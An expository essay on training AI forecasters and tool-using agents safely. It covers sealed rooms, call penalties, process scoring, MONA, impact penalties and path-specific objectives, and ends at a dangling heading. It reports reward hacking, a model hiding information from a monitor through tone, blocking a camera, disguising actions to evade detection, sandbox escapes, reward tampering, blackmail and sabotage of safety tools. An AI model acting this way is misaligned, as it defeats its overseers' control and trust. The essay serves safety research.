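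They deal with this by making the agent favour hypotheses that need little memory during an episode. A hypothesis that needs ℓ memory cells receives a prior weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β lies between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, a hypothesis that needs ten more cells than another starts with a ten-billionth of the weight, other things being equal. The idea is that a hypothesis needs more memory if an episode's outside effects influence that episode's rewards, because it has to model the outside world as well as the room. Without that influence, it can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens.

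The safety theorem concerns "benign" hypotheses, in which an episode's rewards do not depend on outside events that its actions caused. It relies on two main assumptions:

- The true environment and the behaviour of a human mentor, who chooses the actions in some episodes, are among the hypotheses that the agent considers.
- Any hypothesis that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory than the true one.

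The proof also takes for granted that nobody has tampered with the computer. The theorem then states:

lim(β → 0) P(from some episode onwards, the agent always plans with a benign hypothesis) = 1

A severe enough memory penalty can bring the probability as close to 1 as the designers want. The proof uses the fact that the agent's preferred hypothesis eventually becomes accurate and, with a small β, very probably ends up needing no more memory than the truth. By the second assumption, such a hypothesis must be benign. Another theorem shows that, in the limit, the agent earns at least as much reward as the human mentor would.

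The theorem doesn't give the number of episodes before the agent becomes safe. For the early period, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent will learn that opening the door ends its rewards, and that it will learn this well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, still has only informal claims about this period. The algorithm also needs far more computation than any real computer can provide, since it has to simulate the whole world under a huge number of hypotheses.

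The memory assumption has some preliminary support. Cohen and colleagues compared successful neural-network agents on ten standard control tasks and found that those in larger environments tended to use wider networks. The width was 20 units in a task with two state variables and 1,600 in one of the tasks with 24. A closer test would compare agents in one environment with agents in a larger environment that contains it, but Cohen and colleagues found no existing data of that kind.

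The room itself seems more feasible. In their sketch, a glass chamber is surrounded by near-vacuum layers, concrete and a metal cage that blocks radio waves, and they estimate that a large company could afford to build it.

BoMAI works in a sealed room, and its reward is settled before its actions can affect the world outside. Predictors can get the same timing without the room if they train on questions that have already been resolved, as AlphaBet does and FutureWorld does not. But this timing only removes the reward for affecting the world. BoMAI breaks ties between equally good plans arbitrarily, and plans that differ only in their effects outside the room can tie. The sealed room keeps BoMAI from sending messages out during an episode, but a similar agent with a live network connection could send one, and the timing of its reward would give it no reason not to.

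### The answer still reaches the world

People act on a predictor's answers even if its tools are perfectly isolated. Babcock and colleagues cite informal role-playing experiments, started by Yudkowsky, in which a person playing the AI tries to persuade a gatekeeper to release it. They take the results as evidence that the human side of containment is difficult.

A bare probability offers much less room for persuasion than a conversation. Stated to two decimal places, it has 101 possible values and carries at most 6.7 bits. The strictly proper loss also penalises any departure from the posterior, which discourages misuse of the channel that has to stay open. Restricted tools complement the loss by closing the channels it ignores. The combination works only if the number is the predictor's only output. A written explanation of 1,000 characters could carry thousands of bits, and a final-answer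 loss doesn't score it.

The loss barely penalizes small distortions. Moving an answer by 0.01 raises the expected Brier loss by 0.0001. Developers could have the scaffold round every answer to the nearest 0.1. This would leave 11 possible values and raise the expected loss by at most 0.0025.

BoMAI's answers are a bigger problem. The operator decides the reward, so, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, the agent has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can recognise correctness. They consider this tolerable because people can discover a faulty solution and try again. A predictor scored on real outcomes doesn't have that incentive, but its accurate answers can still do harm, for example by starting a bank run or helping someone make a toxin. Isolating the tools doesn't prevent such harm, so the scaffold still needs to check answers before releasing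 them.

Even if every tool is harmless, unconstrained calls can also matter because they affect the predictor's answer. Suppose an old bridge has a 0.5 chance of being faulty, and its owner will keep it open if the predictor puts that chance below 0.2. The predictor has time for one of two simulations. The first is right 90% of the time, whether or not the bridge is faulty. The second flags 32 out of every 41 faulty bridges and never flags a sound one.

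| Simulation | Possible answers | Expected Brier loss | Chance that the bridge stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.09 | 50% |
| Second | 1 or 0.18 | 0.09 | 61% |

The Brier loss is the same for both simulations, and the predictor reports the correct posterior either way. But a predictor that preferred open bridges could choose the second simulation every time and keep more of them open without worsening its score. The claim that unconstrained calls don't matter once the tools are harmless is therefore too strong if the predictor chooses its own evidence and people act on the result.

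This freedom is narrower than the freedom to send messages. It exists only when the two simulations are equally or almost equally useful for the prediction and a limit prevents the predictor from running both. Without the limit, the loss would favour running both, because together they are more informative. The scaffold could also remove the choice by running a fixed set of simulations for every bridge, but then each result could not guide the choice of the next simulation, as it does in the engineer's halving procedure.

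## The view that tool calls should be scored as well as answers

Instead of removing risky tools, some researchers would change the training signal so that it judges the steps of a predictor's trajectory as well as its answer. This is called process scoring. One reason to use it is that success reveals little about how a model behaves along the way. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on office tasks and found that rates of unauthorised side effects varied 4.7-fold between models with comparable success rates.

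Tool calls can be scored without making the answers less honest. The score for the calls is fixed once the tools have returned their outputs, so reporting the posterior still gives the lowest expected loss. This would change if the judge also rewarded a feature of the stated probability, such as confidence.

### A price for every call

The simplest addition is a fixed price c for each call:

training loss = log loss + c × number of calls

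Log loss computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Suppose the penalty for each tool call is 0.01 nats and the prior is 0.5. The predictor can use the public archive, which is right 90% of the time, or the members' database, which is right 95% of the time. Using the database takes four calls, three for the false registration and login and one for the search.

| What the predictor does | Calls | Log loss | Log loss plus price |
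|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no call | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Searches the archive | 1 | 0.325 | 0.335 |
| Runs the same archive search twice | 2 | 0.325 | 0.345 |
| Searches the archive, then messages an outside server | 2 | 0.325 | 0.345 |
| Runs one program that searches the archive and uploads the bridge drawings | 1 | 0.325 | 0.335 |
| Registers with the database and searches it | 4 | 0.199 | 0.239 |

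Without the per-call penalty, all four trajectories that use the archive would tie at 0.325. The penalty makes the repeated search and the separate message score worse than the clean search. But the program that searches and uploads receives the same penalty as the clean search, because the penalty depends only on the number of calls, not on their effects. The penalty also rewards packing several actions into one program, which makes them harder to inspect.

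The false registration still lowers the predictor's total loss, because its three extra calls add 0.03 in penalties but reduce the log loss by 0.127. A penalty above about 0.042 per call would remove this advantage, but would also discourage ordinary research. Suppose a question has many independent sources that are each right 90% of the time, and the predictor has to decide in advance how many to consult. It would consult six at a penalty of 0.01 per call, but only three at 0.045.

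A penalty on tool calls could remove many of the calls that real models make. *CARE-PO* (2026) analysed 221 trajectories in which two language models answered questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and found that 68% of the calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer. However, a plain count of calls treats a repeated call like a productive one and misses cases where the model ignores a clue that would have helped. *CARE-PO* therefore penalizes repeated calls twice and adds a penalty for evidence that the model never obtained.

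Sources disagree about whether penalizing tool calls reduces accuracy. In *R²* (2026), training with a penalty that included a base amount per call cut a vision model's average number of calls by about 15% at comparable accuracy. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) describes another penalty method, OTC, as reducing redundant calls without losing correct answers. But *AdaTIR* (2026) reports that OTC consistently lost accuracy in its tests, including a 14.2% drop in exact-match score. That comparison allowed only one call per question and was used to promote a rival method, so it isn't conclusive.

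A flat penalty on tool calls can also discourage useful ones. *Translate-R1* (2026), which trained a model to decide when to use a translation tool, points out that a flat penalty is the same for languages that need the tool as for those that don't. One alternative it tested applies the penalty only after several attempts without the tool have succeeded. To do the same for a forecaster, developers would have to compare average losses over many similar questions, because one good score may be luck.

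### A judge for each step

A judge can consider what a tool call does, whereas a penalty for making calls does not take that into account. *The spectrum* (2022), by Ought, an organisation working on AI for reasoning and research, makes the general case for judging steps. It contrasts systems that developers adjust according to overall results with systems built from steps that people understand and judge separately. To find out whether iron supplements help, for example, a researcher might clarify the question, search for studies, discard those that are irrelevant or badly biased, and summarise the rest. People can check each step without waiting to see whether the supplements worked.

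Scoring tool calls matters for forecasts about the distant future. A final-answer loss can't use a question about a vaccine's effects in 30 years until those years have passed, but a judge can assess the research immediately. Ought also argued that a system has less opportunity to game its outcome measure if nobody trains it on outcomes.

Ought's question-answering example shows where existing predictors differ from this ideal. In its process-based version, developers train one component to turn questions into searches, another to extract relevant passages and a third to summarise, each on human demonstrations or feedback. An intermediate version keeps most of this structure but learns whichever search strategies lead to highly rated answers. AlphaBet also learns its searches from results. Ought conceded that such methods would attract developers, because end-to-end training can almost always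 improve a system on any single measure.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two approaches on grade-school mathematics. They trained a 70-billion-parameter language model using either the correctness of its final answers or worked solutions written by people. They measured how often the model's final answers were wrong and how often human annotators found a mistake in the reasoning behind correct answers.

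| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

The reward model is a second model that estimates whether each of 96 attempted solutions is correct. In both comparisons, the two kinds of training led to similar rates of wrong answers but quite different rates of faulty reasoning. In one solution with a correct final answer, the model from the first row wrote that "there are 2 days in a day". The reasoning figures are noisy, since annotators often disagreed, but they fit the prediction from the derivation for tool calls that training on answers leaves steps unconstrained when they don't affect the answer.

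Another result from Uesato and colleagues supports training on outcomes. A reward model trained only on final answers matched human labels for individual steps 85% of the time, but matched its own training labels only 77% of the time. Using it as the training signal cut faulty reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warned that this may be particular to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Uploading the bridge drawings doesn't make a forecast less accurate, so training a reward model on forecast accuracy wouldn't teach it to penalise the upload.

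The result therefore depends on what the judge checks. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a small language model receives the question, the type of tool and the input to the tool, and decides whether a competent model could have answered without the call. Training then penalises unnecessary calls. This penalty would discourage the stray message, but the program that searches the archive and also uploads the drawings could pass, because the search is necessary.

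*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) scores each call on whether it names the right tool, has the right structure and runs successfully. A call with the right name but the wrong parameters gets about a third of the credit. An upload that runs without errors could get full credit. The method also rewards a model for covering the steps of a reference solution. Because this encourages extra calls, the method penalises calls beyond a budget. With its example settings, a task that needs four calls has a budget of six, so the stray message could be one of the two extra calls that carry no penalty.

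*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that rewarding any tool call, useful or not, led to very high call rates and many redundant actions. Tool rewards can also affect behavior after they are removed. Models first trained with the method's full set of tool rewards still made three to five calls per question during later training on answers alone, while models without that first stage made about one.

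### Which steps get the credit

In *DeepAgent*, Li, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with separate rewards for completing the task and for making correct tool calls. For each reward, the trainer compares an attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts at the same task. The comparison for task success affects all the text in the attempt, while the comparison for tool calls affects only the text that makes a call or compresses the agent's memory. When a model calls its tools correctly but reasons badly, training can therefore reinforce the calls alone.

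The agent's average score on four benchmarks was 48.1 with this separate credit and 46.1 without it. This suggests that scoring calls can improve performance, but the credit is for correct calls, whether or not they are harmless. The reward for task success also still reinforces every call in a successful attempt. If the agent were a forecaster, both rewards would reinforce a false registration that led to better forecasts. A language model simulated the tools' responses during training, which protected the outside world but gave the agent no experience of real side effects.

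Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, went further and stopped later results from reinforcing earlier steps. MONA, a method from Google DeepMind, stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action to maximise its immediate reward plus all the rewards expected later. MONA chooses it to maximise

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate, made in advance, of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. A plan can therefore extend over many steps, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

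MONA targets reward hacking over several steps, in which no single step earns the undeserved reward by itself. Uesato and colleagues gave the example of an assistant that gradually shifts its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users rate each action separately, their later satisfaction doesn't reinforce the action that changed their preferences. Farquhar and colleagues proved a version of this using the causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues. They showed that an agent under ordinary training can have an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent can have an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval.

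MONA was tested in three artificial environments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The trainer rewarded tests for being valid and correct, but not for being thorough. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that its code could pass without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on independent tests.

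In the second, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In this invented data, the correct decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to hide nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's finances doubtfully, then used that difference in tone to decide. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without information about nationality.

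In the third, an agent on a grid had to push one block into a hole while a camera monitored it. With a long enough planning horizon, ordinary training taught the agent to obstruct the camera with one block and collect the reward twice, but MONA did not.

Applied to a predictor, MONA would score each call by the overseer's approval alone and use the final-answer loss to score only the report. A false registration, or a call that steers the outcome, would get no credit for making the later report more accurate, so training would reinforce it only if the overseer approved. But MONA doesn't help when a single call does the damage and looks good to the overseer, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough to evaluate. A program that both searches and uploads would have to be split into two steps, or the overseer would have to read it.

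The overseer must also foresee which searches are worth making, and this can reduce accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA would have discovered AlphaGo's "Move 37", a winning move that experts first took for a blunder. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

### Penalties for changing the world

An impact penalty measures how much an action changes the world, so that developers don't have to list every harmful effect. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) starts from two examples. A robot crossing a room should walk around a vase, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. A penalty can allow for both, because breaking the vase saves only a little time while the omelette is worth far more than the penalty for the eggs.

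Their measure, relative reachability, compares the current state with a baseline state, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing:

penalty = average over all states s of max(reachability of s from the baseline − reachability of s from the current state, 0)

Suppose a shared folder contains three files that can't be restored once deleted. At the start, all eight combinations of remaining files are reachable. After a predictor deletes one file, only four are, so the penalty, which is the fraction of combinations no longer reachable, is 4/8, or 0.5. Deleting a second file raises it to 0.75. A simpler penalty based only on whether the baseline is still reachable is 1, its maximum, in both cases, so it gives a predictor that has deleted one file no reason to spare the next.

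An impact penalty is especially effective against unconstrained calls. If deleting a file doesn't help the forecast, even a tiny penalty makes the deletion a worse choice. The penalty's size matters only when the side effect comes with better information. If a predictor had to delete a file to use the 95% source instead of the 90% one, the penalty would have to exceed the 0.127 nats it gained to prevent the deletion.

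The choice of baseline matters too. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing things. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, such an agent takes a sushi dish off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. If the baseline is a world where the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt has a reason to put it back afterwards, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. They also simulate what follows in each case, which would catch delayed effects such as an email scheduled for next week.

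Relative reachability counts only lost options, so opening an account under a false name might carry no penalty. Attainable utility preservation gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalises any gain or loss in its ability to achieve them. An account that gave access to a large database would probably count as a gain. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found that the method worked in simple test environments even when the auxiliary goals were chosen at random and nobody had specified what counted as a side effect.

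Both measures are hard to use outside small simulated worlds. Nobody can list the possible states of the internet, and a leak has no impact by these measures if the description of the world omits who has seen the drawings. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adds that attainable utility preservation requires calculating the best possible performance on every auxiliary goal and offers no principled way to set the size of the penalty.

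They replace the auxiliary goals with a group of overseers, such as smaller language models, each of which scores the proposed action a and a cautious alternative a₀:

penalty = λ × Σᵢ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

Here qᵢ is the score from overseer i. The system subtracts this penalty from the agent's own rating of each action and takes the action with the highest result. After each action, it raises λ if there was a violation and lowers it slightly if not. With a target of one violation per 100 actions, a violation raises λ by 99 times as much as a safe action lowers it. The long-run violation rate then stays at or below the target, as long as a large enough λ would eliminate violations. In experiments with coding tasks and text games, the actual rates came close to the targets. But the system has to find out when a violation occurs, and a leak may go unnoticed for months or forever.

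### Removing a reason without adding a penalty

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) instead train an agent as if its actions had no effect on the parts of the world it shouldn't exploit, which they call delicate. A person's political beliefs are an example, since it is hard to write down which beliefs the agent should promote.

In their illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing on it beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. A path-specific objective calculates the reward as if the person stayed on the path whatever the agent did, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, the agent will use the short route, since it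 can still benefit from changes that have already happened.

For a predictor, the delicate part could be the outcome. If a call would raise an event's probability from 0.5 to 0.9, a path-specific objective scores the call against the outcomes that would have occurred without it, half of which are "yes". The expected log loss then can't fall below 0.693, so training doesn't favour steering, while consulting the 90% source still reduces the loss by the full amount. If the predictor has already made the steering call for some other reason, the objective for its report takes the changed world as the starting point, and the honest answer is 0.9.

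A predictor that counted only what it could learn from a call would make the same calculation, but now the training signal enforces it. Developers could also treat account ownership as delicate. They would then score the false registration as if no account existed afterwards, which removes the benefit of the database. To do this, they need to identify such states in advance and estimate what would have happened without the call. Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments alone can't, in general, determine these effects when the agent acts over several steps, so developers need simulations or further assumptions.

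A path-specific objective does nothing about the stray message. Sending the message never lowered the loss, so there is no incentive to remove, and the objective doesn't discourage sending it by accident. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is "stable" in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm.

They demonstrated the limitation with simulated recommendation systems whose users became more interested in whatever they saw. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some drift. An impact penalty would discourage drift whatever its cause, but applying it would require measuring how much drift each recommendation produced.

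### A target for the whole chain

Training on a final-answer loss aims for the best result, which leaves many trajectories tied. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a model to produce each chain of reasoning with a particular probability. The Explainer in co-author Bengio's later Scientist AI design also generates intermediate steps.

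Let X be a question, Z a chain of reasoning and Y the answer. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so it assigns one to the question, chain and answer written out together, p(XZY). By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a chain given the question and the answer is

p(Z | X, Y) = p(XZY) / Σ p(XZ′Y)

where the sum runs over every possible chain Z′. Nobody can compute that sum, because there are far too many chains. Hu and colleagues use a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a method that trains a model to sample objects in proportion to a reward. With p(XZY) as the reward, the trained model should sample chains in proportion to their posterior probability, and nobody has to calculate the sum.

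Hu and colleagues showed how this differs from maximising a reward by asking a language model for random whole numbers up to 100, all equally likely. The original model strongly favoured some numbers. They then trained it with PPO, a standard method for maximising reward, and rewarded every valid number equally. The model learned to give valid numbers but remained heavily skewed. The equal rewards left its choice among valid numbers unconstrained, just as a final-answer loss leaves stray messages unconstrained, so its choice still depended on the original model's biases. GFlowNet training made the numbers almost uniform.

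In one experiment, a model with 6 billion weights added and subtracted whole numbers using a calculator. Whenever the model wrote an equals sign, the calculator evaluated the expression before it and added the result to the text. The calculator handled only two numbers at a time, so the model had to break longer sums into steps. Training used 50 worked demonstrations and 1,000 further questions with answers, all with three or four numbers.

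| Method | Accuracy, 3 numbers | Accuracy, 4 numbers | Accuracy, 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 examples in the prompt | 35.5% | 21.0% | 10.5% |
| Imitating the worked steps | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

The PPO model produced chains that scored well but contained no valid calculator calls. Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to the reward, which came from a language model that could not distinguish good reasoning from bad. A model that sampled chains in proportion to the same reward was much more robust, because it didn't concentrate on a few chains with misleadingly high scores. *Proof Flow* (2024) later applied this method to formal mathematical proofs.

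This target breaks all ties between tool calls, in the sense that it gives every chain one correct probability. Suppose only two chains lead to the right forecast, one with a clean search and one with the same search plus a stray message. If the language model assigns the clean chain four times the probability of the other, a perfectly trained sampler sends the message 20% of the time. Sending it more often to serve a hidden goal would depart from the target.

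But 20% is not a safe rate, and nothing in the target makes it safe. A chain's probability reflects how plausible it is as text, which need not correspond to its side effects. The same command can write to a private folder on one machine and a public one on another. If scripts in the training data often upload their results, a chain that uploads confidential drawings may be quite probable. The calculator experiment could not reveal this problem because the calculator only returned numbers.

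A sampler that matches a distribution also can't avoid a harmful chain altogether. If a chain that deletes a shared file has a posterior probability of 0.001, a perfect sampler has a 63% chance of producing it at least once in 1,000 questions. Developers could change the target distribution by multiplying a text's probability by a score for how well it satisfies some constraint, as Hu and colleagues describe. Multiplying the weight of the chain with the stray message by 0.01 would cut its share from 20% to about 0.25%. Developers would then again need a judge or an impact measure to supply the score.

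### When the judge becomes the target

A predictor trained on approval can learn to win approval it doesn't deserve. MONA removes the incentive to plan ahead for this, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent is still rewarded for manipulating whoever approves its current step. For example, an agent requesting a search might exaggerate the search's importance in its explanation. They note that letting the agent explain its actions makes such one-step hacking more likely.

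Training against a monitor can also teach a model to conceal a behaviour instead of giving it up. Suppose the false registration improves the forecast by 0.127 nats, and the judge adds a penalty of 1 nat whenever it detects it. If the judge detects a plain registration half the time, the expected penalty is 0.5 nats, which exceeds the gain. If it detects a disguised one only 5% of the time, the expected penalty is 0.05 nats, and training favours the disguise. Raising the penalty to 10 nats would deter that disguise, but not one that the judge detects only 1% of the time.

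The loan experiment shows that a model can learn to get around a monitor, but it is weaker evidence that the monitor caused the concealment. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's signal, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The model still hid the nationality in its tone. The researchers think the original model already tended not to mention nationality, and that this shaped what it learned.

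MONA is meant to address the concealment problem by stopping later success from reinforcing the disguise. In one example, an agent earns money by sending malicious code and learns to compress the code so that a scanner misses it. Under ordinary training, the profit reinforces the compression. Under MONA, the compression is reinforced only if it looks useful to the overseer in advance. Developers can also keep some monitors out of training and use them only for inspection, so that the model never adapts to them. Overman and Bayati's overseers are similar in that they restrict an agent's choices during use without retraining it.

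MONA's protection depends on approval that comes before the results. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of a model make decisions from the rewritten text, and based approval on those decisions. The trained model soon learned to signal nationality to the copy through its tone. A judge of tool calls that checks whether each search improved the forecast would have the same weakness, and would approve the false registration because it worked.

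### Whether scoring calls gives the predictor a stake

Bengio and colleagues want a predictor with no preference about what happens in the world, but a penalty for side effects seems to train one into it. The designers of the agent that takes the sushi off the belt wanted it to leave things alone, but the penalty gave it a reason to control what other people did. A predictor penalised in training for deleted files might likewise learn to protect files from everyone, including their owners.

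This objection applies less to some forms of process scoring. A penalty for each call depends on what the predictor does, not on what happens as a result. A path-specific objective removes an incentive to influence the world without adding another. Comparing each action with inaction at that moment avoids rewarding an agent for preventing changes that other people would have caused.

A judge can also assess a call from its text and likely effects before it runs. The signal then doesn't depend on what happens afterwards, much as consequence-invariant training can penalise a wrong forecast about a bank run without penalising the bank run. This only partly answers the objection, because if the judge approves calls that it expects to have good consequences, training still selects for calls with those consequences, as far as the judge can foresee them. The predictor may come to pursue what the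 judge wants, which is safer than pursuing accuracy by any means but is still a preference about the world.

Developers who want the predictor to have no preferences about side effects can have a separate component choose the tool calls. They can then score that component on its calls and train the predictor only on the probabilities it gives. A preference about side effects would then develop in the component that causes them. The predictor could estimate the risk of each proposed call without having learned to prefer any of them, but the component might still learn to propose calls whose risks the predictor underestimates.

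## Do models scored on results keep their unscored actions harmless?

Restricting a predictor's tools or scoring its calls is worthwhile only if the predictor would otherwise use the tools to do harm. A final-answer loss scores all unconstrained calls equally, so the mathematics can't show which ones a trained model will make. The main views differ on what will determine that choice.

### Idle calls or old habits

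Some people expect unscored calls to be mostly harmless. They reason that leaking a file doesn't improve a predictor's score, so training shouldn't teach it to leak. Harmful calls should then be no more common than they would be if nothing guided the choice among the available calls. Most stray calls would be repeated searches, failed programs and pointless lookups. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that training with no signal towards dangerous predictors should rarely produce one.

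Others expect unscored calls to reflect a model's existing habits. Before a language model is trained to forecast, it has already acquired behaviour from human-written text, and often from earlier rewards. A loss that doesn't score this behaviour creates no pressure to remove it. If so, two predictors with equal accuracy but different training histories should make different unscored calls. Some of these calls should be harmful in recognisable ways, such as getting around a restriction. Good habits might also persist, so a model trained to respect other people's files might go on respecting them.

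Both sides agree that the loss rewards calls that improve the forecast, so a model registering with false information to reach a better source supports neither side's prediction. More useful evidence comes from cases where a harmful action didn't improve the score, or where a harmless action would have improved it just as much.

### Tool calls that faded away

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) comes close to holding accuracy fixed while tool use varies. Its experiments trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on competition mathematics problems. The model could run Python code before answering, and it earned a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. One version learned through ReTool, an existing method. Another learned through the study's own method, TACA (Transition-Aware Credit Assignment), which adjusts the credit that tool calls receive. Each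 version made 25,600 attempts in the first 100 training steps:

| | ReTool | TACA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 49.17% | 48.09% |
| Attempts that used the tool | 1.49% | 75.76% |
| Tool calls | 730 | 54,924 |
| Calls that ran successfully | 79.45% | 86.28% |
| Share of correct answers that involved the tool | 0.84% | 87.34% |

Under ReTool, accuracy rose while the model increasingly answered without running any code. The calls nearly stopped and did not become harmful, which fits the prediction of people who expect idle calls. However, the prompt had told the model to run code at least once, and in more than 98% of its attempts it ran none. The reward did not depend on following that instruction. Developers who write "do not contact outside servers" in a prompt and then train only on answers are relying on the same kind of instruction.

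Before any training, the prompt to use code cut the model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 20.96% to 5.51%. Calls therefore probably hurt accuracy at first, so training on results would have tended to discourage them. The TACA and ReTool models were equally accurate in training but differed on new problems. The TACA model averaged 33.24% on the six benchmarks, while the ReTool model averaged 28.59%, hardly better than the 28.33% of a model trained without tools. The extra calls may not explain the whole gap, because TACA changes more than the number of calls and the comparison used a single random seed.

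The study also shows how rewarding answers can discourage tool calls that didn't cause the error. In the common training method it analyses, all the text in an attempt shares the credit or blame for the final answer. Models tend to try again after a program fails, so wrong attempts often run longer and contain more code.

Suppose three right attempts each have two turns, with 40 tokens (word fragments) of code per turn, and one wrong attempt has six turns, with 60 tokens of code per turn. The average reward over the 12 turns is 0.5, and after scaling, each token in a right attempt gets a credit of +1 and each token in the wrong one gets −1. The code gets 3 × 2 × 40 = 240 in positive credit and 6 × 60 = 360 in negative credit, so its net credit is −120 even though three of the four attempts succeeded. In a group with both right and wrong attempts, the net credit for code is negative exactly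 when the wrong attempts contain more code per turn than the right ones.

A larger model with 3 billion weights went wrong differently under this method. It kept calling the tool at about the same rate, but fewer of its programs ran successfully, and its accuracy eventually fell below that of a baseline without tools. Its calls became wasteful, much like the 68% of calls that *CARE-PO* found removable.

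These results support expecting idle calls only when the tool has few chances to do harm. The programs had three seconds to run, and the experiments counted calls and failures but not side effects. Because a wrong step in a sum harms nobody, the same limit applies to the faulty reasoning that Uesato and colleagues found behind correct answers.

### Habits that outlast their reward

If habits carry over, a model's history should still influence behaviour that doesn't affect its current reward. Two experiments described earlier fit this. When Hu and colleagues rewarded every valid number equally, the model kept favouring the numbers it had favoured before. Models that had once been rewarded for using visual tools also kept making extra calls when only their answers were scored.

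Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February, while training a model called Mythos Preview, the company noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. The model did this even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic attributes the habit to other training tasks whose prompts did mention one, and it undid three days of training to remove it.

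Notes to an absent reviewer do no harm, but Anthropic also tested whether dangerous behaviour carries over. Its researchers trained a large model on 80 real training environments where it could earn the reward by cheating instead of doing the assigned task. They then put the model through simulated scenarios in which another language model made up the results of each tool call. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own reward function. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as badly.

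This experiment is much better evidence than an incident report because it compares one model before and after the extra training. Rewarding the model for cheating on one set of tasks led to harmful actions in other settings. But these actions still served whatever task the model had, and Anthropic describes the result as a strong motivation to achieve high scores. The experiment therefore supports the general claim that behavior carries over from training to other settings, but it didn't test calls that leave the score unchanged.

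In some other cases, it is less clear that the harmful action would score better than a harmless one. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* covers a November 2025 Anthropic paper about a model trained on coding environments, which began cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools. Nobody had trained or told it to do so, and helping a malicious actor isn't an obvious way to raise a coding score. In a set of case studies, Anthropic describes models that acted against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model or to steer a human coworker. Some altered records or hid changes to code. Anthropic collected these cases to make abstract risks concrete, so they are evidence that models can act this way, but not of how often they do.

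Habits may also come from the text that models first learn to imitate. Anthropic believes that Claude attempted blackmail in earlier tests because of internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company also says that newer models no longer behave this way. This is a developer's diagnosis of its own model, and a stronger test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes such text.

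### Going after the stored answer

Looking up a recorded answer brings the loss to zero, so both sides expect a predictor to do it whenever it can. Such cases therefore can't show whether unscored calls are idle or habitual, but they affect how far developers can trust the scores. According to Anthropic, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used an unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed sandbox during an evaluation. A model that Anthropic deliberately mistrained also tried repeatedly to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task.

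A few leaked answers can distort a comparison of forecasters. Suppose a predictor has a true Brier loss of 0.17 and finds the stored answer to 5% of the questions. Its measured loss falls by 0.0085, to about 0.16. That drop is slightly larger than the gap between the highest and lowest of the five losses that Turtel and colleagues compared. A cut-off date like AlphaBet's prevents such leaks only if the predictor can't reach anything outside the archive.

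Developers may also be slow to notice when a model stops doing what they asked. According to a Washington Post story in the AI Incident Database, a group of OpenAI models did something other than answer the questions in a cybersecurity test, and the company's staff did not notice for weeks.

### A cybersecurity test that reached real people

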